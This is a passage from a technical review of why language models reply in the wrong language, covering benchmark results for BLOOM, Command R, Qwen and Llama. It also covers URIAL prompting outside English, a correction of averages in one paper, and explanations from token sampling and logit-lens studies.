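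| Chinese | 98.5% | 17.0% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 23.7% |
| Arabic | 100.0% | 51.8% |
| French | 99.3% | 98.3% |

Marchisio and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's difficulty with demonstrations in other languages. The model may have treated the demonstration as the start of a real conversation and continued in the demonstration's language. Drift into English can't explain the failures in English.

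### BLOOM's translations

Translation provides earlier evidence about base models, and the expected language is always clear. In *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, Bawden and Yvon (2023) tested BLOOM, an open base model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, trained on 46 languages. They had it translate news sentences using a prompt that gave the source language's name, the sentence, an equals sign and the target language's name. They then used fastText to count the outputs in the wrong language.

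| Direction | Outputs | Wrong language, no example | Wrong language, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 3,003 | 189 (6.3%) | 44 (1.5%) |
| French to English | 3,003 | 49 (1.6%) | 24 (0.8%) |
| English to Hindi | 2,507 | 509 (20.3%) | 76 (3.0%) |
| Hindi to English | 2,507 | 38 (1.5%) | 8 (0.3%) |

A single example removed most of the errors, as it did for Command R Base. Hindi had by far the highest error rate, and it made up only 0.7% of BLOOM's training text, compared with 12.9% for French and 30% for English. Of the 509 outputs that were not in Hindi, 476 were in English. The original sentences were also in English, so the counts don't show whether the model tends to write in English generally or to stay in the language of the input.

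The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Bawden and Yvon asked "What is the French translation of the sentence", followed by the sentence, half of the outputs were not in French, and most of those were in English. With the same question about Hindi, only 10 outputs were in Hindi. One model rarely produced the right language with one prompt but did so four times out of five with another, so a base model's wrong-language rate means little unless the prompt is also reported.

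These counts also leave out some text in other languages. BLOOM often translated a sentence correctly and then added Spanish, German and Italian versions until it reached the length limit. Bawden and Yvon cut each output after the first translation before identifying its language. When BLOOM translated a set of French sentences into English, this cut raised its score for overlap with a reference translation from 2.7 to 40.3.

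They also tried examples in other languages. For translation from Bengali to English, an example of French translated into Arabic gave a score of 8.4 before the cut and 28.0 after it. With an example of Bengali translated into English, the score was 29.9 either way. The unrelated example was nearly as effective at getting BLOOM to translate, but much less effective at getting it to stop in the right place.

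### A newer and smaller base model

Command R, Llama 3 and BLOOM are old models, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Measurements on newer base models are harder to find because most developers report this benchmark only for tuned models. Lopo and colleagues ran the benchmark on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the base version of the small model whose Indonesian answers scored poorly.

| Prompt for Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cross-lingual LPR | Cross-lingual LCPR | Monolingual LCPR |
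|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 19.8% | 29.4% | 65.3% |
| Template, no demonstrations | 35.4% | 44.7% | 59.3% |
| Template, five demonstrations | 50.6% | 56.8% | 54.5% |

In the cross-lingual setting, the template and demonstrations helped again, though far less than with Command R Base. In the monolingual setting, they made the results worse. The LCPR fell from 81.2% to 31.9% in Japanese and from 72.5% to 37.6% in Turkish, although it rose in Vietnamese. Lopo and colleagues suggest that demonstrations in several languages gave the model conflicting signals.

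Size may explain the difference. Command R has 35 billion parameters, 70 times as many as this model. It may have inferred that each answer matches the language of its question, while the small model was just exposed to a mixture of languages. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess. Still, the result suggests that demonstrations in other languages won't always help a base model.

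The small model's LCPR on English requests was only 45.3%, lower than in most of the other languages, so its failures were not all slips into English. Lopo and colleagues raised its cross-lingual LPR from 19.8% to 85.1% without any demonstrations by adjusting its internal activations towards the wanted language, which suggests the problem was not simply an inability to write the languages.

### Chat models

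The evidence on tuned models covers many more languages. *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MULTIQ* (Holtermann, Röttger and colleagues, 2024) tested six open chat models on 200 simple questions translated into 136 languages. Llama 2 70B answered in the language of the question 21.4% of the time, usually replying in English instead. Mistral-7B matched the question's language 62.3% of the time, although its developers intended it only for English.

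When the models used neither English nor the language of the question, they often chose a related or neighbouring language. Three of them answered Luxembourgish questions mostly in German, Galician in Portuguese and Croatian in Italian. Answers in the language of the question tended to be more accurate, but this may be because models reply in that language more often when they handle it well. Mixtral, however, was slightly more accurate when it replied in English, at 37.0% compared with 35.0%.

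Later chat models score much higher on the Language Confusion Benchmark. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B passed 99.0% of the monolingual requests and 81.4% of the cross-lingual ones. Its monolingual pass rate was more than twice that of the tuned Llama 3. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same improvement for the 8-billion-parameter models and attributes it to multilingual tuning. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) gives cross-lingual line-level pass rates of 93.0% for both Command A and Qwen 2.5 72B, and 91.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

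The language identifier may have caused some of the remaining errors. All three of those models had their lowest rate in Indonesian, which is very close to Malay, and the identifier would produce this pattern if it mistook some Indonesian lines for Malay. This could also explain part of Command R Base's low Indonesian score. A score in the low 90s therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one answer in twelve was in the wrong language.

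Stray characters are even rarer. In a test of translation into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, *Language Confusion Gate* found unwanted Latin characters in 0.67% of responses from GPT-5-Chat, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.35% from Claude Sonnet 4. The rate for the open model Qwen3-235B-Instruct was 5.07%.

The language of the demonstrations still matters for recent small models. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on six models of up to about 4 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The models were probably tuned versions, because the paper's other tests used a chat layout. Each prompt had four demonstrations, and they tested every pairing of demonstration language and target language.

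Models used the wrong language more often when the target language had a non-Latin script. However, demonstrations in languages with non-Latin scripts caused less confusion in other languages than demonstrations in languages with the Latin alphabet. English belongs to the group that caused more confusion, even though models know it best. Similarity between the demonstration and target languages made little difference, with all correlations below 0.3.

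## How URIAL performs outside English

The URIAL demonstrations are in English, and so are the 1,000 requests in Just-Eval, the test set Lin and colleagues used with them. To use the method in Spanish, an evaluator has to translate both. Ponce and Etchegoyhen did this for Spanish and French in the first version of *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (March 2025) and added Basque in a later version.

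### The translated test

The comparison covered three setups for each model: the base model given a bare request with a field for the answer, the base model given the URIAL prompt, and the developer's tuned version given the same request in its usual chat layout.

The two main models were Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B. EuroLLM's training text was half English, 6% French and 6% Spanish. Meta has not published such figures for Llama. Of the two tuned versions, only Llama's had also been trained on human preferences.

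Ponce and Etchegoyhen translated the requests with ordinary machine translation systems and with GPT-4o. GPT-4o could do better on long requests, but it refused to translate some sensitive ones and sometimes answered a request instead of translating it, the opposite of the fault seen in base models. A native speaker of each language then checked and corrected all the translations. The URIAL prompt and its headings went through the same process, so the software could stop a base model's output when it began a new query heading in Spanish or French. The base models used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.1.

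GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on the aspects used in the original evaluation. For the other languages, it also scored language consistency, meaning whether the response was in the same language as the request. This criterion has a small flaw, because a correct answer to "translate this sentence into English" could lose marks.

### Answer quality in French and Spanish

The scores below are averages of helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement.

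| Model | Language | Bare request | URIAL | Tuned version | Tuned minus URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Spanish | 3.25 | 3.79 | 4.47 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French | 3.10 | 3.75 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| EuroLLM 9B | English | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 0.02 |
| EuroLLM 9B | Spanish | 3.13 | 4.09 | 4.46 | 0.37 |
| EuroLLM 9B | French | 3.06 | 4.12 | 4.43 | 0.31 |

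URIAL beat the bare request in every row. Its lead averaged about 0.8 points in Spanish and French, compared with 0.4 in English, mainly because the bare request did much worse outside English. The bare request's average fell from 3.62 in English to 3.14 in the other two languages, while URIAL's fell only from 4.06 to 3.94.

The tuned versions had their largest lead in depth. In Spanish, Llama scored 3.17 for depth with URIAL and 4.38 after tuning, but the difference in clarity was only about half a point. EuroLLM's engagement score with URIAL matched its tuned score in Spanish and was slightly higher in French. The greetings and friendly endings in the demonstrations still seem to work after translation.

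Llama's factuality score was about 0.3 points lower in Spanish and French than in English, both with URIAL and after tuning. One would expect this if the base model had learned less in those languages, or could reproduce less of what it had learned when answering in them.

### An error in the published averages

Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that in-context learning falls further behind tuning in languages other than English. They report that URIAL's average drops from 4.27 in English to 3.98 across all three languages, while the tuned versions stay at 4.45.

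However, 4.27 is EuroLLM's English score alone. Llama scored 3.85, so the two models average 4.06, the figure they also give when discussing model size. The fall is therefore about 0.08.

They seem to have made the same mistake with safety. They say that URIAL gave safer responses, and report its English average as 4.98, just above 4.96 for the tuned versions. But 4.98 is again EuroLLM's score. Averaging it with Llama's 4.79 gives about 4.88, which is below the average for the tuned versions.

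EuroLLM's English score with URIAL also differs between two of their tables, from 4.27 in the one on model size to 4.09 in the one on languages. The 4.09 is probably a copying error, since all five quality scores in that row match those in the Spanish row. The published average of 3.98 for the three languages is also correct only if the English score is 4.27.

With the corrected figures, the tuned versions lead URIAL by an average of 0.40 points in English and 0.52 in Spanish and French. If 4.09 were right, the English gap would be 0.49, nearly the same as in the other two languages. Outside English, Llama's gap narrows from 0.77 to 0.69, while EuroLLM's widens from 0.02 to 0.34.

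About half of the widening for EuroLLM comes from its tuned version, which scored higher for depth in Spanish (4.30) and French (4.24) than in English (3.87). It would be odd for a model trained mostly on English to give more thorough answers in Spanish. The tuning data could be responsible, or GPT-4 may have graded Spanish and French answers more generously.

In the study, the tuned versions had higher average quality in all three languages. The study provides only weak evidence that quality drops more with URIAL than with tuning when the language changes.

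Outside English, safety with URIAL fell sharply in only one of the four cases, Llama in Spanish. Llama scored 3.69 there, compared with 4.79 in English and 4.93 for its tuned version in Spanish. Its French score was a little higher than its English one. EuroLLM's score fell slightly, from 4.98 in English to 4.82 in Spanish and 4.95 in French. A bad translation of the prompt can't fully explain Llama's drop in Spanish, because EuroLLM lost so little with the same Spanish text.

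### Answering in the right language

URIAL also made the base models much more likely to answer in the language of the request. These are the language consistency scores, out of 5.

| Model and language | Bare request | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 4.79 | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 4.68 | 4.74 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM 9B, Spanish | 4.22 | 4.93 | 4.97 |
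| EuroLLM 9B, French | 3.88 | 4.92 | 4.88 |
| Average | 4.39 | 4.87 | 4.94 |

The compressed scale makes these differences easy to underestimate. If GPT-4 had given every response either a 5 or a 1, the averages would mean that about 15% of responses to bare requests were in the wrong language, compared with 3% of those with URIAL and 1.4% of those from tuned models. The true shares are unknown because GPT-4 could also give mixed answers scores in between.

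The models also differed in a way the average doesn't show. EuroLLM improved a lot with URIAL and did slightly better in French than its tuned version. Llama's French score rose only from 4.68 to 4.74, so the translated prompt did little to fix that problem.

Like the line-level pass rate, this score measures only the language of a response, not whether the model answered. A response that didn't answer would get a lower helpfulness score, but the published averages don't show how often each kind of accidental translation occurred.

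The prompt also signals the expected language, because a Spanish request follows a Spanish preamble and three Spanish answers. A high score therefore shows that the model can continue in Spanish after a long Spanish text, but not that it would respond in Spanish without that text. Marchisio and colleagues avoided this problem by never using demonstrations in the language they were testing.

### Code and runaway text

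Some base models responded with computer code to requests that had nothing to do with programming. Ponce and Etchegoyhen used search patterns to find these responses, and also counted outputs that ran on without end. Both kinds of output are useless to the reader, but a few of them can go unnoticed in an average score.

| Model and language | Runaway text: bare, URIAL, tuned | Unrelated code: bare, URIAL, tuned |
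|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 1.4%, 1.9%, 0.3% | 0.5%, 0.0%, 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 3.0%, 0.4%, 0.1% | 1.1%, 0.0%, 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 3.1%, 1.6%, 0.4% | 1.4%, 0.0%, 0.2% |
| EuroLLM 9B, English | 2.0%, 1.3%, 3.8% | 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.1% |
| EuroLLM 9B, Spanish | 5.7%, 1.7%, 0.8% | 9.5%, 0.0%, 0.1% |
| EuroLLM 9B, French | 5.0%, 2.4%, 0.6% | 14.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 4.8%, 13.4%, 0.0% | 19.0%, 0.2%, 0.5% |
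| EuroLLM 1.7B, English | 13.5%, 5.5%, 2.1% | 23.5%, 0.1%, 0.5% |

URIAL removed nearly all of the code from the outputs. A bare request gives the model little indication of what kind of document it is continuing, and a short text with a heading and an empty field can look like part of a program. The three full answers in URIAL's prompt are in ordinary prose, which makes a continuation in code much less likely.

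The code probably also lowered the language scores. EuroLLM produced far more code than Llama and had the lowest language consistency with bare requests. If GPT-4 gave every piece of code a 1 for language, code would account for about half of the points EuroLLM lost in each language. Its score of 3.88 in French would then be weaker evidence of a preference for English than it seems.

URIAL was less reliable at preventing runaway text, and it made the problem worse for the smallest Llama. One possible reason is that the demonstrations contain numbered lists, which a weak model can easily continue forever. However, the count depends on how runaway text is defined. An earlier version of the paper counted outputs in which a sequence of characters repeated more than five times, and these made up only 1.3% of the smallest Llama's URIAL outputs.

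### Basque

Basque is a harder test than French or Spanish, which have plenty of text on the web, and a method that needs no tuning data would be more useful there. In an earlier version of their paper, Ponce and Etchegoyhen cited Basque as a language that had its own base models but often lacked public tuned versions to compare them with. A few months later, in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz and 11 co-authors (2025) released instruction-tuned models for Basque and their training data.

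This made it possible to test Latxa 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with further training on Basque text. The Basque requests come from *Judging Instruction Responses in a Low-Resource Language* (Ponce, Gete and colleagues, 2026).

| Score for Latxa 3.1 8B in Basque | Bare request | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.89 | 3.96 | 4.70 |
| Factuality | 3.39 | 4.04 | 4.54 |
| Depth | 2.30 | 3.55 | 4.44 |
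| Engagement | 2.66 | 4.08 | 4.30 |
| Average of five quality scores | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 |
| Language consistency | 4.59 | 4.89 | 4.93 |
| Safety | 3.13 | 4.39 | 4.56 |

The pattern in Basque is much the same as in Spanish and French. URIAL raised the quality average by a full point and left it 0.58 below the tuned version, a smaller gap than Llama's in any of the other three languages. Language consistency came close to the tuned level. So URIAL can work in a small language, at least when the base model has had extra training in it. The result doesn't show how well URIAL would work in Basque on a general model such as Llama 3.1 itself.

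These grades need more caution than the French and Spanish ones because they depend on how well GPT-4 can judge Basque. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque models that handle images and text, compared model judges with four native speakers who rated 199 responses. It found the model judges promising, but their ratings still differed from the human ones, and it advises against relying on model judges alone. Ponce and Etchegoyhen had no human ratings to compare with GPT-4's in any language, which they acknowledge as a limitation. An error that affects all three conditions equally wouldn't change their order, but GPT-4 might overrate one of them if it can't recognize unnatural Basque.

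### Small models

Size made much more difference than language. Ponce and Etchegoyhen also tested Llama 3.2 1B and EuroLLM 1.7B, though only in English.

| Model | Bare request | URIAL | Tuned version | Safety with URIAL | Safety after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

The smaller models' average score was 1.23 points lower than the larger models' with URIAL, and about 0.7 lower with tuning. The gap between URIAL and tuned scores grew for both families, roughly doubling for Llama from 0.77 to 1.50. A developer who trains small models to compare collections of text, as Qian and colleagues did, would therefore be using URIAL where it works least well. Scores this low could still separate good models from bad ones, but much of the difference might come from runaway text and other failures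 of form.

The small Llama scored 2.79 for factuality with URIAL, and its tuned version scored 3.92. Tuning is unlikely to have added that many facts to a model with a billion parameters. More likely, the base model already contained facts that its answers left out, so its URIAL score understates its knowledge.

The safety scores are harder to interpret. The tuned EuroLLM 1.7B scored only 1.63, well below its base model. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the lack of preference training may be responsible, and note that it is hard to judge the safety of generally poor answers. A base model that responds to a harmful request with nonsense may look safe without refusing it.

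An earlier version of the paper tried to improve the small base models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. It used about 64,000 English pairs. With URIAL, quality rose from 2.70 to 2.88 for Llama and from 2.96 to 3.12 for EuroLLM, still below the tuned versions. Llama's safety score dropped from 3.51 to 1.89. DPO is of little use for evaluating base models anyway, because a model trained with it is no longer a base model.

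### The number of demonstrations

Ponce and Etchegoyhen tried 6, 12 and 24 demonstrations instead of three, and found that using more sometimes lowered language consistency. This is surprising, because each extra demonstration should have given the model more evidence of which language to use. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a longer prompt will work better, even though Zhao and colleagues found that 10 to 30 good demonstrations helped in English.

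Evidence from ordinary few-shot prompting also favours short prompts. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested two base models (XGLM-7.5B and Llama-2-13B) and three chat models (Llama-2-13B-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on nine datasets in 56 languages. The prompts had zero, two, four or eight demonstrations of the same task. The demonstrations were always in the language of the test question, and the surrounding template was in English.

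Where demonstrations helped, most of the benefit came from the first two to four. They generally helped on tasks that required writing, such as answering a question about a passage or translating. On classification tasks, they often made the base models worse. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, for example, four demonstrations raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy by 2.3 points in Japanese and lowered it by 10.3 in English. The evaluators scored the base models by likelihood on these tasks, so the models didn't need demonstrations to learn the answer format.

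Zhang and colleagues also replaced the correct answers in the demonstrations with random ones. The base models lost less than 4 points on classification tasks. On XQuAD, the reading comprehension test where mT5 showed accidental translation, XGLM lost 24.6 points and Llama-2-13B lost 26.7, while the chat models lost less than 10. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in English when they mixed up URIAL's answers. These results are a good reason to have a fluent speaker check a translated prompt, since a mistranslated query that no longer fits its answer could substantially lower a base model's score.

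Choosing demonstrations for their similarity to the question, rather than at random, made little difference on such tasks. It raised Llama-2-13B's score by 1.3 points on XQuAD and 0.5 on TyDi QA. This suggests that a fixed prompt like URIAL's may not lose much, but even the random demonstrations were examples of the task being tested, unlike URIAL's.

### Which language the demonstrations should be in

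An evaluator could keep the English demonstrations, translate them into the test language, or use several languages at once. Ponce and Etchegoyhen used only translated prompts in their main comparison, so it doesn't show how much the translation contributed. Command R Base's results show that demonstrations in other languages can work very well, but those demonstrations either came with explicit instructions or were in several languages.

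*Blessing of Multilinguality* (Tu, Xue and Shi, 2025) compared all three options on eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini. All eight were instruction-tuned, so the results may not carry over to base models. Each prompt had six demonstrations of the task. Wherever the dataset allowed it, the demonstrations for a given question differed only in language between versions. The mixed version drew its languages at random from a list of widely used ones.

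The three tests cover school mathematics (MGSM), everyday cause and effect (XCOPA), and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (XL-WiC). The accuracies are averages for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Estonian.

| Test | English demonstrations | Mixed languages | Language of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 57.1% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
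| XCOPA | 55.9% | 66.1% | 71.6% |
| XL-WiC | 44.4% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

Across all models and tests, mixed-language demonstrations beat English ones in 18 of 24 comparisons, and demonstrations in the language of the question beat mixed ones in 22 of 24. English was usually the worst choice, which agrees with Philippy and colleagues' finding that English demonstrations cause relatively high language confusion.

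Part of the improvement is probably in the format of the answers. XL-WiC has only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Llama scored 29.7% in Persian with English demonstrations, so many of its outputs must have lacked a usable answer. It scored 58.0% with mixed demonstrations and 62.3% with Persian ones. The wording around each question was in the question's language, so a Persian question after six English ones would have looked different from everything before it.

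Tu and colleagues also tested whether the presence of other languages helps by itself. They kept the demonstrations in English and put an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before each one. On XCOPA, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.5% when these sentences were in English and 64.7% when they were in several languages. Using several languages for the demonstrations too raised the score only to 66.2%, so most of this model's gain did not depend on the content of the demonstrations. Across six models, mixed-language sentences improved the score in 16 of 18 cases, but only 9 of these improvements were statistically significant. Adding sentences in a single language helped less reliably, and French sentences lowered the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score on MGSM from 55.9% to 52.1%.

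Machine translation may be good enough for translating the demonstrations in a prompt. When Tu and colleagues translated the English demonstrations with Google Translate, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.6% on MGSM, about the same as with the dataset's own professionally translated ones. On XCOPA it scored 70.5%, about a point lower than with that dataset's own demonstrations. However, these demonstrations only had to convey a task. A URIAL prompt also has to set a style, and an unnatural translation would be a poor example of it.

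None of this tests which language a model writes in, because the answers were numbers, single words or choices, and the worked solutions in the mathematics demonstrations were always in English. A model could get full marks on the Thai questions without writing any Thai. Demonstrations that improve accuracy could still make the model more likely to answer in the wrong language, as happened when Lopo and colleagues gave a small Qwen base model examples in several languages.

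For a URIAL test of answer quality in Spanish, the best-supported choice is a Spanish prompt checked by a fluent speaker. For a test of whether the model answers in the language of the request, a Spanish prompt makes the task too easy. A fairer prompt would have three demonstrations in three other languages, each answered in the language of its query. Comparing the same model's language scores under both prompts would show how much it had relied on the Spanish text in the Spanish prompt.

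## Why models drift into English

A base model that translates a Spanish question and a chatbot that answers it in English may be failing for different reasons. The base model was trained on plenty of text in which a translation follows the original, while many chatbots were trained to answer using mainly English examples. Researchers have also looked for causes in how models choose individual tokens and in their internal computation, and these causes could affect both kinds of model.

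### Continuing a translation page

A base model has to predict text from many kinds of document, so a good prediction depends on which kind it is continuing. For a prompt x and a possible continuation y, this can be written as a sum over document types d:

P(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

Here P(d | x) is the probability that a text beginning with x is a document of type d, and P(y | x, d) is the probability of y in such a document. The formula describes an ideal predictor of text. A real model doesn't have to contain a list of document types, but training should push its predictions toward the ideal predictor's.

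Take "¿Cuál es la capital de Australia?" with nothing before it, and these invented probabilities:

| Document type | Probability given the question | Spanish answer comes next | English translation comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with answers | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| School worksheet | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Phrasebook or translated sentence pairs | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Forum page | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

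The Spanish answer has a probability of 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10, or about 0.22. The English translation has a probability of 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.90, or about 0.23. This model would translate the question slightly more often than it would answer it, even though it nearly always gives the right answer when the document is clearly a quiz.

Now put a demonstration e before the question, such as the capital of Peru with the answer "Lima". If the demonstration depends only on the document type, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

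P(d | e, x) ∝ P(d | x) · P(e | d)

Only the ratios between the values of P(e | d) matter. Suppose such a demonstration is 50 times as likely in a quiz as in a phrasebook, and twice as likely in a worksheet or forum page as in a phrasebook.

| | No demonstration | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with answers | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.995 |
| School worksheet | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Phrasebook or sentence pairs | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
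| Forum page | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Resulting chance of the Spanish answer | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Resulting chance of the English translation | 0.23 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

The first demonstration does most of the work, as it did for Command R Base in the cross-lingual setting.

This account rests mostly on reasoning, since nobody seems to have measured these probabilities in a real model. The most direct evidence for it is that Command R Base often translated instructions instead of following them. Marchisio and colleagues expect some language switching in any base model because pre-training text contains translations.

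Pretraining data can contain many translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, an older Google model. It found that 1.4% of the natural-language training examples were bilingual and counted more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages. A model's chance of producing a translation depends on how common translations are among texts that begin like the prompt. For a short, isolated Spanish question, that share could be much higher than 1.4%. If most translations on the web have English on one side, that would also explain why the unwanted language is so often English.

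An experiment by Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, comes closer to showing cause and effect. They trained three base models further on either ordinary text in several languages or translated sentence pairs. Each pair consisted of a language name, a sentence, a second language name and the translation. When asked to translate, the models trained on pairs often produced the right translation and then kept generating text. One output gave a correct Chinese sentence, then the label "Marathi:" and some rambling Marathi. Chinese and Marathi were in the same group of training languages, so the model was continuing the kind of document it had just learned.

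On widely used languages, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 7.47 for overlap with reference translations after training on translation pairs, compared with 25.52 after training on ordinary text. All the prompts contained three demonstrations, so demonstrations don't always overcome what a model has learned about a format. The experiment shows that translation pairs in training can cause unrequested translation, though the test was itself a translation task and the training was unusually concentrated.

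The document account applies mainly to base models, because a chat layout leaves little doubt that an answer should come next. The account also explains whole translated requests much better than it explains a single English word in the middle of a Korean sentence.

### The choice of a single token

A stray English word in a Chinese answer could be due to chance, since sampling will sometimes select an English token if it has a reasonable probability. To see where this happens, Marchisio and colleagues had the tuned Command R answer 15 Chinese requests, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.75. Five of the answers contained English. Among 1,500 tokens, they found nine switching points, where an answer went from Chinese to English.

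At each position they calculated the entropy of the model's prediction, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens:

H = −Σ_w p(w) log p(w)

Average entropy was 1.228 at the nine switching points and 0.356 elsewhere. The software chose among an average of 3.56 tokens at the switching points and 1.61 elsewhere. In one case, the English word "called" was the third most likely token but had a 22.1% chance of selection.

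Nine points is a very small sample, and top-p sampling would produce some of the difference anyway. With a top-p of 0.75, the software can pick a lower-ranked token only where the top token has a probability below 0.75, so unexpected tokens in any language will tend to come from high-entropy positions. Average entropy was also similar in answers containing English (0.353) and in the rest (0.365).

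The effect of temperature is stronger evidence. Across six languages with non-Latin scripts, Command R's monolingual word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) to 86.5% at temperature 1. In Japanese, it fell from 96.9% to 74.5%. Chance clearly matters for single words, at least in this tuned model, and it should matter in the same way for base models.

Greedy decoding can't fully prevent language confusion, however, because the wrong-language token is sometimes the most probable one. *Language Confusion Gate* examined Qwen3-8B, a tuned model from Alibaba, as it translated into languages with non-Latin scripts. Where the model confused languages, the wrong-language token was the top choice 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

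At some of the points in the Qwen study, a wrong-language token was available but not chosen, so the 56.74% can't be read as the share of Command R's nine switches that would still have happened with greedy decoding.

Beam search also tests whether English results only from unlucky draws. It keeps several partial answers at once and looks for the one with the highest overall probability, so it should reduce English if unlucky draws are the only cause. Compared with greedy search, keeping ten partial answers reduced Command R's stray words in the monolingual setting, raising the word-level pass rate from 97.8% to 99.0%. But in the cross-lingual setting, the line-level pass rate fell from 74.1% to 68.4%, so whole lines in the wrong language must often have been the model's most probable output.

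#### Why an English token might rank first

One possible reason is a bias in the last step of the computation. The model has a vector (a list of numbers) h for the current position and a vector e for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score before conversion to a probability is:

score = ‖h‖ · ‖e‖ · cos(h, e)

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors match in direction, and ‖e‖ is the length of the token's vector. A token with a longer vector can score higher despite a slightly worse match. Suppose that ‖h‖ · cos(h, e) is 10.5 for the right Hebrew token and 10.0 for an English one, and that their vectors have lengths 1.0 and 1.1. The scores are then 10.5 and 11.0, which makes the English token about 1.6 times as probable.

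The Qwen researchers looked at the longest 5% of token vectors in several models. In Qwen3-8B, these included 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.61% of tokens in the Latin alphabet and 0.14% of tokens from the group for less common languages. When they divided out the lengths in one example, the wrong-language tokens dropped out of the top ten. They caution that vector length explains only some errors. It can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, whose tokens both tend to have long vectors.

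#### What follows the first wrong token

One wrong token can also change everything after it. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* tested this on the tuned Llama 3 8B, which passed the monolingual line-level check only 36.5% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.9% when the researchers replaced the token at each switching point with the one that a version tuned on several languages would have produced.

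The replacement repaired about half of the failures. Italian rose from 34% to 86%, but Hindi rose only from 8% to 37%. In the remaining failures, the model presumably switched back to English later, which suggests a persistent bias toward English in those answers.

### English inside the model

A model processes each token through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts the token's vector. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's vector into a prediction. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's vector, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

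*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur". The model correctly produced the Chinese for "flower", but in the middle layers the most probable token was the English "flower", which was not in the prompt. Fill-in-the-blank questions written entirely in Chinese gave a similar result.

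In the largest model, with 80 layers, the pattern had three stages:

| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost all tokens about equally likely |
| 41–70 | The right word, mostly in English |
| 71–80 | The right word in Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training text. They reject the simpler explanation that the model works in English and translates at the end. Most of the information in the middle-layer vectors has no direct effect on the predicted token, so the logit lens doesn't detect it.

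These prompts also led to correct Chinese answers, so an English-like middle stage is normal in this model and can't by itself explain a failure. Something must go wrong when the model moves from the concept to the requested language.

#### The Translation Barrier Hypothesis

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that this last stage causes much of the poor text that models write in smaller languages. They tested two tuned models with about 8 billion parameters each, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on translating 400 words from each of three languages into 36 others.

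For each word, they read the output of the later layers with the logit lens and checked it against translations in all the languages except the source. If a model had to translate the Spanish "gato" into Marathi, for instance, and an earlier layer produced "cat", it had found the right concept. If the final output was not a correct Marathi word, the model had failed to express it. For a word x and a model with L layers, the translation loss is:

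TL(x) = max_{i<L} M′(output of layer i) − M(final output)

M′ is 1 if the layer's output is correct in any language other than the source, and M is 1 if the final output is correct in the target language. Otherwise each is 0. The share of failures due to translation is the total loss divided by the number of wrong final answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 words right, and all 40 were also correct in an earlier layer. If an earlier layer was correct for 45 of the 60 wrong answers, the share is 45/60, or 75%.

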